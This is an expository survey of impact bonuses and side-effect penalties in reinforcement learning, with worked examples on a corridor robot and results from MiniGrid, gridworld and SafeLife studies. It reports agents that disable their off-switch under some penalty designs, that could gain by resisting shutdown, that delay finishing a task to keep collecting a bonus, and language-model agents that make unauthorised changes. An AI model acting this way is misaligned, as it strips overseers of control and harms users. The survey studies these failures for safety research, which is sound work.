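Suppose a robot is close to the object it needs. If it does nothing, it stays there and scores 0.8. Two possible actions would move it away and score 0.6 and 0.5. A method that only compared these two actions would favour the one that scores 0.6. Their gains over doing nothing are −0.2 and −0.3, so training on the gain discourages both.

Guo and colleagues use the gain both during training and when the robot is operating. During training, the robot's policy generates eight candidate actions for a situation, and the learning algorithm makes those with a positive gain more likely and those with a negative gain less likely. During operation, the program checks the gain of each action before the robot carries it out. If the gain is below 0.05, the policy generates a second version using information from both predicted futures, and the robot carries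 out a blend of the two.

The robot succeeded in 74.2% of attempts on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, it reached 99.8%, up from 98.5%. These totals don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the gain and how much from revising actions during operation.

Unlike CAI, the gain can be negative, and it depends on the task. An action that changes the scene greatly without helping or hurting the task has a gain of 0, so the robot receives no reward for influence alone. The comparison doesn't protect the vase either, because breaking it along the way doesn't lower the gain if the scoring function considers only progress towards the goal.

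## Why these rewards help when task rewards are sparse, and when they do not

In many sparse-reward tasks, the agent has to move or open something to reach the goal. A robot can't reach the last room of a maze without opening the doors on the way, so a bonus for opening doors leads it towards the goal long before it first receives the task reward. The results fit this explanation fairly well. RIDE had its largest lead in MiniGrid mazes full of doors and gained nothing in Super Mario Bros., and C-BET was the only method in its study to solve the hardest version of ObstructedMaze tested. But RIDE fell behind curiosity in DoorKey, even though a locked door blocks the way there, and an impact bonus helped simulated robots map buildings even though they could only drive and turn.

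These rewards may also help because random behaviour seldom touches objects. When Seitzer and colleagues' robot arm moved at random, it had influence over the object in only 3.3% of its steps, and a bonus raises that share. But a fixed bonus for touch also sped up learning, so this explanation doesn't favour rewarding influence in particular.

The bonus may also help because it can outlast bonuses for novelty and surprise, which leaves the agent something to learn from until it finds the goal. In Raileanu and Rocktäschel's twelve-room maze, RIDE's bonus outlasted the others, and C-BET's exploration policy was almost random when its counts never reset. But a lasting bonus isn't always better, and it matters most before the agent first reaches the goal. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards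 in MiniGrid, and an ordinary count bonus did best when the agent observed simple grid codes. They argue that its decline helped because the bonus stopped competing with the task reward once the agent had found the goal.

Finally, what qualifies as a change stays the same in new layouts, since a door opens the same way in every maze. RIDE explored mazes with changing layouts much further than the count bonus did, although part of this advantage may come from resetting the counts. But not every impact bonus transfers. In Parisi and colleagues' tests, C-BET's policies had some success in all ten environments, while those trained with RIDE did little better than random behaviour.

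### Choosing the right object

Some of the gain comes from specifying which object matters, before the program measures any influence. In the CAIMAN experiments, a novelty bonus restricted to the box provided much of the benefit of causal action influence.

ContactExplorer and Seitzer et al.'s method also require the designer to choose the object. RIDE and C-BET don't, so their gains can't come from such a choice, but they can still benefit from the environment. In MiniGrid, almost everything an agent can change is a door, key, ball or box, and most of these matter to the task.

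### When changing things is not progress

All of these explanations assume that an agent that changes more things is more likely to make progress on its task, though designers rarely state this. The assumption is true in a maze of locked doors but less true in a room with one key and nineteen loose toys. If picking up each object gives the same bonus, 95% of the available bonus in that room has nothing to do with opening the door.

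Order can matter too. In RedBlueDoors, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to open a red door before a blue one, but a bonus for opening doors rewards either order. A robot that carries a tray past a row of vases does best if it changes nothing on the way. In other tasks, the most useful action is to gather information, which may leave the environment unchanged.

### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues constructed an example of this last problem. A machine has a display and an alarm, which will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. Play mode keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit in a randomly chosen colour, and the agent controls the digit with two buttons. In both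 modes, the agent's observations alternate between the display and the alarm.

The agent already knows the rule that governs the display, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing. But the display is the only thing that responds to its actions after the start. Viteri and colleagues calculate empowerment from the last observation after a fixed number of actions. This is 1 bit if the observation comes from a working display, because the agent can choose between two digits. It is 0 if the observation comes from the alarm or from a display that is off. An agent that inspects with probability s therefore has an average empowerment of

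(1 − s)/2 bits per step.

Average empowerment is 0.5 bits for an agent that never inspects and 0 for one that always does, so every policy that maximises empowerment skips the inspection. The same holds for policies that maximise the discounted total, for every discount factor between 0 and 1 and any number of look-ahead actions. With γ = 0.99 and a look-ahead of one action, keeping the display on adds about 50 bits to the total.

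Causal action influence would favour the same choice if the designer picked the display as the object. If the agent's three actions are equally likely, a working display scores 0.92 bits and one that is off scores 0.

Viteri and colleagues compare what the two choices teach by asking whether one agent's record could replace the other's. The inspecting agent's record can replace the playing agent's because it contains the answer and every observation of the alarm, and a program can generate typical display readings from the known rule. The playing agent's record is not enough to recover the answer. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. These two cases produce the same record but have different answers, so any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, and none can guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip.

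This measures the worst case. If long delays are unlikely, a long silence is good evidence that the alarm will never ring, so the playing agent's average uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

A surprise bonus also favours playing, because the colours are random, and so does a count bonus over any fixed period of at least 64 steps. Information gain, however, which rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain about how the machine works, leads it to inspect at every discount factor below 1. Rewards for learning can also go wrong. In a separate example, two rewards based on how far the agent's beliefs move favoured learning three facts one at a time over learning four at once.

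These results concern the best policy under each reward, not the policy a learning algorithm would find in practice. The example is also unusually severe because the choice is permanent. An agent that could inspect later would lose less by playing first.

### How a lasting bonus changes the best policy

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task. Suppose a robot arm earns a weighted bonus of 0.05 per step for holding an object, as it might with causal action influence. Putting the object on a shelf earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, holding the object forever is worth

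0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5,

so the arm does better if it never finishes.

If the arm waits one step before finishing, it gains the bonus but the task reward falls in value from 1 to 0.99, so it does better by waiting whenever the bonus is above 0.01 per step. If the episode has a time limit and the arm can tell how much time is left, its best policy is then to hold the object until the last moment and put it on the shelf. Its success rate would be perfect, so the problem would be visible only in how long it takes.

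A fading bonus limits the delay. If the nth step of holding earned 0.05/√n, the bonus would fall to 0.01 at the 25th step, and from then on the arm would gain nothing by waiting. The form of the task reward also matters. If the arm earned 1 for each step the object stayed on the shelf, finishing would be worth 100. CAIMAN's task reward has this form and is far larger than the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

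Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 1 when the corridor door is open and 0 when it is closed. With γ = 0.99, the robot gets a reward of 0.99 for opening the door, −0.01 for each further step with the door open, and −1 for closing it. If the robot opens the door and closes it on the next step, the discounted total is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. If it leaves the door open forever, the discounted sum of the −0.01 rewards is −0.99, so the total is again 0.

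The same cancellation happens with any potential. The discounted total is always −Φ of the starting state if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also show that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Shaping can still speed up learning because it changes when the rewards arrive. The robot gains 0.99 when it opens the door, before it has ever seen the goal.

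Impact bonuses can't take the form of potential-based shaping, because they are meant to give a larger total reward to an agent that changes its environment more. RIDE rewards an agent for closing a door as well as for opening it, whereas shaping subtracts the reward for opening the door when the agent closes it. RIDE and C-BET also use counts, so their bonuses depend on the agent's history and not only on the states before and after an action.

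### What the task reward already pays for

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) note that E3B and NovelD aren't potential-based either, so both may change the best policy. They tested when these bonuses help agents that must remember what they have seen. In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid by trial and error and remember it. Any step off the path resets the agent's position. The researchers compared five networks with memory and one without, training each ten times.

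Without a bonus, the agents with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts. The E3B bonus raised the success rate from 16% to 56% for an agent using RetNet, a recent type of network, but only from 14% to 17% for one using an LSTM, an older type. The success rate of the agent without memory fell from 6% to 0%. The bonus led agents to try more squares, which helped only if they could remember the results.

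The LSTM improved much more in a task that required it to find and remember a single object. Its success rate rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 98%. In a third task, agents had to repeat a list of symbols in reverse. Their actions did not affect which symbols they saw, and neither bonus made a substantial difference.

Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed only the task reward in MysteryPath. RetNet's success rates were:

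| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Also for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Also for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |
| With a small cost for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |

What the agent was rewarded for mattered more than how often it was rewarded. Rewarding progress along the path removed most of the need for a bonus, and adding E3B then lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory. The reward for re-entering known squares also gave frequent feedback, but not for progress, and both bonuses still helped.

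The penalty for leaving the path was only 1/128 per step. An agent that knows the path never incurs it, so the penalty does not change the best policy. Yet without a bonus, every agent ended with a success rate of 0%, because it learned to stay on squares it knew were safe until time ran out. Both bonuses prevented this, although E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses worked by getting the agents moving again, not by outweighing the penalty. A similar penalty caused no such collapse in the object-memory task, where the agent could not avoid it in an equivalent way.

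### Measured changes in behaviour

A guarantee that an intrinsic reward leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't determine what an agent learns in limited time. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested three intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid: a count bonus, curiosity, and maximum entropy, which rewards acting unpredictably. They tested each alone and with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which modifies an intrinsic reward so that the best policy stays the same. None of the three is an impact bonus, so the results are only indirect evidence about RIDE or causal action influence.

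The divergence measures how much the time each trained agent spent in each square differed from that of an agent trained without a bonus. It ranges from 0, when the two agents occupied every square equally often, to 2, when they had no squares in common.

| Reward | DoorKey | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
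| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A divergence of 0.62 means that the agent would have to shift about 31% of its time to other squares to match the agent without a bonus. Some of this difference may be chance, since two agents trained the same way from different random seeds would also differ.

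FourRooms has four connected rooms, a goal in a random place and nothing to move or open. All three bonuses lowered the average return there, and GRM prevented this only for the maximum entropy bonus. The agents spent too much time exploring inside rooms instead of going to the goal. In the larger version of DoorKey, only agents with the count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it.

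A large divergence isn't necessarily bad. In RedBlueDoors, the agent without a bonus never found an efficient route, and the curiosity agent came closer to ideal behaviour despite a divergence of 0.77. Agents with GRM also behaved differently from the agent without a bonus, sometimes more so than agents with the unmodified reward did.

Kayal and colleagues found the opposite in FourRooms, where their count agent learned fastest. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that Kayal's study may have used a single map in each run, but Kayal and colleagues describe the start and goal as random. Kayal and colleagues trained for about twice as long and gave the count bonus a weight of 0.005, while Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used a weight of 1. At a weight of 1, seeing anything for the first time earns as much as the largest possible task reward, so the difference in weight may explain part of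 the disagreement.

Kayal and colleagues also recorded when each agent first found the reward. In an empty room, agents took an average of 15,452 frames without a bonus, 18,428 with the count bonus and 8,918 with curiosity. These differences are tiny compared with the 40 million frames of training, so a bonus helps little when random behaviour soon reaches the goal. Finding the reward early doesn't guarantee learning from it. In DoorKey, the maximum-entropy agent reached the goal before the curiosity agent did, but took longer to reach it a third time.

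The count bonus lost its lead when the agents received images instead of grid codes. It then relied on counts of short codes computed from the images, and it performed poorly on most tasks. Maximum entropy, which doesn't require recognising states, did slightly better in DoorKey and FourRooms.

### Learning where to pay the bonus

Most designers choose one weight for the whole environment, even though exploration may be useful in one room and a distraction in the next. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that learns a weight for each state. The agent receives

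r = task reward + α · β(s) · b,

where b is a curiosity bonus, α is a fixed factor of 0.001, and a small network chooses β(s) between 0.1 and 2. Training adjusts this network to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus β(s) · b and the discounted task reward that the agent goes on to receive. A second term keeps the weights close to 1 unless the data favour something else. The method thus turns the premise that exploration leads to progress into something the program can check as it learns.

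In four MiniGrid tasks with doors, the method generally learned faster and more consistently than fixed-weight curiosity. In DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, the learned weights fell towards their minimum late in training, which reduces the agent's incentive to keep exploring once it can complete the task. But a high weight doesn't prove that exploring in a state is useful, because states near the goal tend to come before success whatever the agent explores there.

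In a large empty room, the method had no clear advantage over a fixed weight. Most episodes ended without task reward, so the network had nothing to correlate with the bonus, and the weights stayed close to their starting value. Before the first success, when an agent with a sparse reward most needs guidance, the method therefore behaves like a bonus with a fixed weight.

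## How side-effect penalties measure unwanted change

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use this example to introduce side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task does not require and its reward does not cover. The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty for side effects. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the way people have left a room may reflect how they want it.

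AI agents still have this problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks carried out with software tools. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs. They also did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, and a test that checked only the goal would have missed those changes.

### Penalising influence or penalising change

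One proposal from Amodei and colleagues is to penalise an agent for having influence, even if the agent never uses it. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, whatever it plans to do with the water. Empowerment is an obvious candidate for the quantity to penalise.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains that penalizing empowerment would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely the agent controls its environment, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses offers two choices, press or don't press, so it adds only 1 bit. Someone who writes down the agent's actions adds far more, though the notes may affect nothing else. Notes on the corridor robot would distinguish all 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, which is 10 bits. The penalty could also lead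 a robot to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues that penalising only a loss of empowerment has a different problem. A robot could destroy one object and replace it with another without losing empowerment, so it would receive no penalty for the destroyed object.

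The other proposal, which most later work follows, is to penalise change. At each step the agent receives

r = task reward − λ · d(s, s_base),

where s is the state it has just reached and s_base is the baseline, the state with which the program compares it. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict ban because some tasks need irreversible changes. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, so a ban would rule it out. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

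### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the start state, but it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer restore the start state, so it can avoid much of the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first. They call this interference, which means stopping changes that would have happened without the agent.

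The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The inaction baseline fails in another test, where the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty at every step that the rescued vase stays whole. After collecting the reward, the agent does best to put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

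*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. With this baseline, the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. At the next step, the vase is whole whether or not the agent acts, so the agent receives no further penalty.

This baseline misses delayed effects unless the program also looks ahead. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still whole, and when it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A model predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing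 more, and this is compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing from the start of that step.

Even with rollouts, the penalty can give an agent no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. In another example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one.

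For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with inaction since the start of the episode after all. The agent then has a reason to close the door, but it may also have a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that designers need a new baseline that encourages offsetting like closing the door but not offsetting like returning the vase. Another possible solution is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent would gain by resisting shutdown, and that many tasks have no clear finished state.

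Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add that the agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

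### Measuring the deviation

**State distance.** The most direct measure is the distance between two descriptions of the environment:

d = ‖φ(s) − φ(s_base)‖.

With the corridor robot's two-number embedding, opening the door and breaking the vase each incur a penalty of 1. The penalty depends heavily on how the program describes the environment. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on its representation.

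**Relative reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues penalise the agent for making other states harder to reach. If the fastest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is R(x; y) = γ_r^N, where γ_r is a discount factor such as 0.99. If there is no route, the reachability is 0. The measure is the average loss over all states y:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s_base; y) − R(s; y), 0),

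where |S| is the number of states. The maximum with 0 means that gains in reachability neither cost anything nor cancel losses.

Ignoring the robot's position and the lamp, the corridor has four states. In the baseline, the door is closed and the vase is whole. If the robot can open the door, close it or break the vase in one step each, the reachabilities with γ_r = 0.99 are:

| State to reach | From the baseline | After opening the door | After breaking the vase |
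|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, vase whole | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Door open, vase whole | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Door closed, vase broken | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Door open, vase broken | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.005** | **0.50** |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 100 times the penalty for opening the door. With γ_r = 1, opening the door would carry no penalty, because the robot can close it again.

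Averaging over all states also makes the penalty grow with the damage. A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It would reach its maximum as soon as the agent broke one vase, so it would not discourage the agent from breaking 99 more.

**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner and colleagues start from the possibility that the designer has chosen the wrong task reward and will correct it later. They want the agent to remain able to pursue the correct goal, which nobody has yet written down. The program therefore uses a set of n auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

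d = (1/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Here Q_i(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random, because an action that ruins one goal often ruins many others.

Suppose the corridor robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the far end of the corridor. Each has a value of 0.90 if the robot does nothing in this step. Opening the door saves a step on the way to the far end and raises the value of that goal to 0.91, so the average change is 0.005. Breaking the vase reduces the value of the flower goal to 0, so the average change is 0.45.

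Relative reachability penalizes only losses, but this measure also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, since it can't pursue any once it is off.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages desirable changes. In the wind example, the agent would incur a penalty for closing the door to save the vase. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only actions with negative effects.

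### Gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in the sushi and vase environments and in a third, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Completing each task earned a reward of 50. The researchers scored the trained agents from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best safe behaviour, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In the table, "high" means that the agent performed well or close to the best possible:

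| Environment | No penalty | Start state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | high | high | high |

These results are for the version with γ_r = 0.99. With the penalty, the agent solved the box problem under every baseline, but the wrong baseline made it behave worse than it did with no penalty. With γ_r = 1, the offsetting in the vase environment disappeared because the agent could reverse the rescue and so received no penalty for it.

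The researchers gave the program a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. For each test, they also chose λ from eight values by comparing scores that already took safety into account. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable λ exists in these small environments, but not that a designer could find it without knowing which side effects to look for. The exact measure also requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, and an environment with a million states has a trillion pairs.

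*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports similar tests of attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. With the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for both gains and losses, the agent behaved as well as possible in all five, while an agent with no penalty did so in only two. Changing one design choice was enough to cause a failure. With the start-state baseline, the agent disabled its off-switch and interfered with a moving pallet. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt, and with a penalty for losses alone, it disabled the off-switch. Turner expects that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised gains, so these results don't favour one measure over the other.

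### SafeLife

SafeLife, from Wainwright and Eckersley, is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It neither gains nor loses points for green patterns, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of the episode with those that would be there if the agent had never acted.

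*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal unrelated to green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarise each screen in one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The program spent another million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this reward, then trained the agent on the task while slowly raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

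The results below compare this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Building, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Removing red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty for distance from the start state. When no new cells appeared at random, it limited side effects well, and did so better than attainable utility preservation both when the task was to remove red cells and when there were more green patterns. But the agent earned less task reward, partly because it was penalized even for moving a crate that it could move back. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no task reward.

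The penalty sometimes raised the task reward, for reasons that are unclear. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have acted as a kind of shaping, which would be surprising because the auxiliary goal was unrelated to the task. They also can't explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, when more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode had a new level, the penalty still reduced side effects, though side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

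### When doing nothing is best

An agent that does nothing receives no penalty under either inaction baseline, so doing nothing is its best policy if λ is too large. In the SafeLife experiments, the agent became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. In the earlier gridworlds, the limit was exactly 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the program scaled this loss to 1. Finishing the task therefore gave a net reward of 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

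Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that this may fail, because the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe range of λ in between.

The corridor gives a simple case. Suppose the short route to the goal earns 1 but breaks the vase, while a long detour spares the vase but delays the reward until discounting has reduced it to 0.4. The robot has to open the door on both routes. If it pays once for each change, and the penalties themselves are not discounted, its totals are:

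| Choice | With state distance | With relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 0.4 − λ | 0.4 − 0.005λ |
| Break the vase | 1 − 2λ | 1 − 0.505λ |

With state distance, the robot's best choice is to do nothing when λ is above 0.5 and to break the vase when λ is below 0.5. No value of λ makes the detour best. With relative reachability, the detour is best for every λ between 1.2 and 80, because this measure penalizes the door so much less than the vase. A safe range for λ can therefore depend on whether the deviation measure separates necessary changes from harmful ones.

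Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where this separation fails. The penalty for the AI system that controls the plant depends on the total mass of waste, so the system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Raising λ shuts the plant down, and lowering it leaves the risk of toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

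They expect inaction to become a greater problem as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement can eventually change the weather. An agent that could predict this would receive a large penalty for almost anything it did, unless the deviation measure distinguished harmless changes in the weather from hurricanes.

Language models can also learn inaction. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write computer-checked proofs. When the only training signal was a penalty for steps that produced errors, success fell to about zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting anything. Three other signals without a penalty kept success well above zero in every run. When the penalty was combined with a credit for good steps, training collapsed in two runs, but the model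 reached perfect success in the third.

These penalties apply to specific actions rather than to deviations from a baseline, so the experiments provide evidence about inaction but don't help choose a baseline. Badly chosen rules had a similar effect in a simulation of airline customer service. The model could obey a general rule to confirm before acting by never taking the risky actions, and its performance collapsed within a few rounds of training.

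Li and Shi recommend keeping a reward for completing the task and using the penalty only to influence how the agent does it. They tested this on command-line tasks, with a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting a database. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on the task reward alone. It also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. The success rates were 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Both models failed at most of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about how such a penalty would affect the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds.

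## Where the bonus and the penalty oppose each other and where they agree

A designer who wants an agent to experiment with its surroundings without wrecking them could add both terms to the task reward:

r = task reward + β · b − λ · d,

where b is an impact bonus and d is the deviation that a side-effect penalty measures. How well this works depends on what b and d have in common. The results for the corridor robot below follow from the definitions by arithmetic, not from experiments that combined the two terms. Unless stated otherwise, they leave out discounting and the robot's own position.

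### When the two terms cancel

RIDE measures the distance between the state after an action and the state before it. A state-distance penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline measures the distance between the state after an action and the state that doing nothing would have produced. In a world that stays still unless the agent acts, doing nothing leaves the state as it was, so the two distances are the same. (Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that inaction has this property in static environments.) If the bonus and the penalty also use the same embedding, the agent receives

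r = task reward + (β/√N(s′) − λ) · ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖.

On the first visit to a state in an episode, N(s′) is 1 and the distance is multiplied by β − λ, so the penalty only reduces the weight of the bonus. For example, β = 0.1 with λ = 0.04 gives the same reward for a first visit as β = 0.06 with no penalty. If λ is larger than β, the agent in effect has a penalty of weight λ − β and no bonus. Inaction rollouts make no difference, because in a static world nothing more happens while the agent waits.

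On later visits, the count shrinks the bonus but not the penalty. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the factor is 0.05 on the first visit, 0 on the fourth and negative after that. The combined reward therefore discourages repetition more than RIDE alone does. This doesn't protect the vase, because breaking it always leads to a state the robot hasn't yet visited in that episode, so the count never reduces the bonus.

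### The door and the vase

Suppose that opening the door and breaking the vase each change the embedding by 0.5, and that β is 0.1. Each then earns a bonus of 0.05. With state distance, each also costs 0.5λ. With relative reachability and γ_r = 1, the door costs nothing because the robot can close it again, while breaking the vase puts half of the corridor's four states out of reach and costs 0.5λ. The bonus minus the penalty is:

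| λ | Door, state distance | Vase, state distance | Door, relative reachability | Vase, relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With state distance, no value of λ deters the robot from breaking the vase while still rewarding it for opening the door. Rescaling the embedding doesn't help, since the bonus and the penalty grow or shrink together. With relative reachability, any λ above 0.1 does both.

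The task reward can raise this threshold. In the earlier example, the short route through the vase was worth 1 and the detour around it 0.4, and the robot had to open the door on both. Breaking the vase now gains the robot 0.6 in task reward and 0.05 in bonus, so with relative reachability λ has to exceed 1.3 instead of 0.1. Without the bonus, the threshold would still be 1.2. With state distance, the detour is better than the short route only if λ is above 1.3, and better than doing nothing only if λ is below 0.9, so still no value works.

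It therefore matters whether the penalty measures something different from the bonus. Raileanu and Rocktäschel left the problem of distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future research. Relative reachability draws one such distinction, between changes the agent can undo and changes it can't.

Turner and colleagues describe the penalty in attainable utility preservation as a distance in an embedding. Each coordinate is the highest reward the agent could still obtain for one auxiliary goal. The penalty has much the same form as RIDE's bonus, but its embedding represents what the agent can achieve instead of what its surroundings look like. In the earlier example with two auxiliary goals, opening the door changed the average value by 0.005 and breaking the vase changed it by 0.45. With β = 0.1, any λ between about 0.11 and 10 gives the robot a net reward for opening the door and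 a net penalty for breaking the vase.

### When the world moves by itself

The cancellation depends on a world that changes only when the robot acts. Suppose a conveyor belt is about to drop a vase, and the embedding again changes by 0.5 when the vase breaks. If the robot does nothing, the vase breaks and RIDE gives a bonus of 0.05. The stepwise penalty is zero because the vase breaks in the baseline too. If the robot stops the vase from falling, the bonus is zero because nothing has changed since the previous step, but the penalty is 0.5λ because the vase is broken in the baseline.

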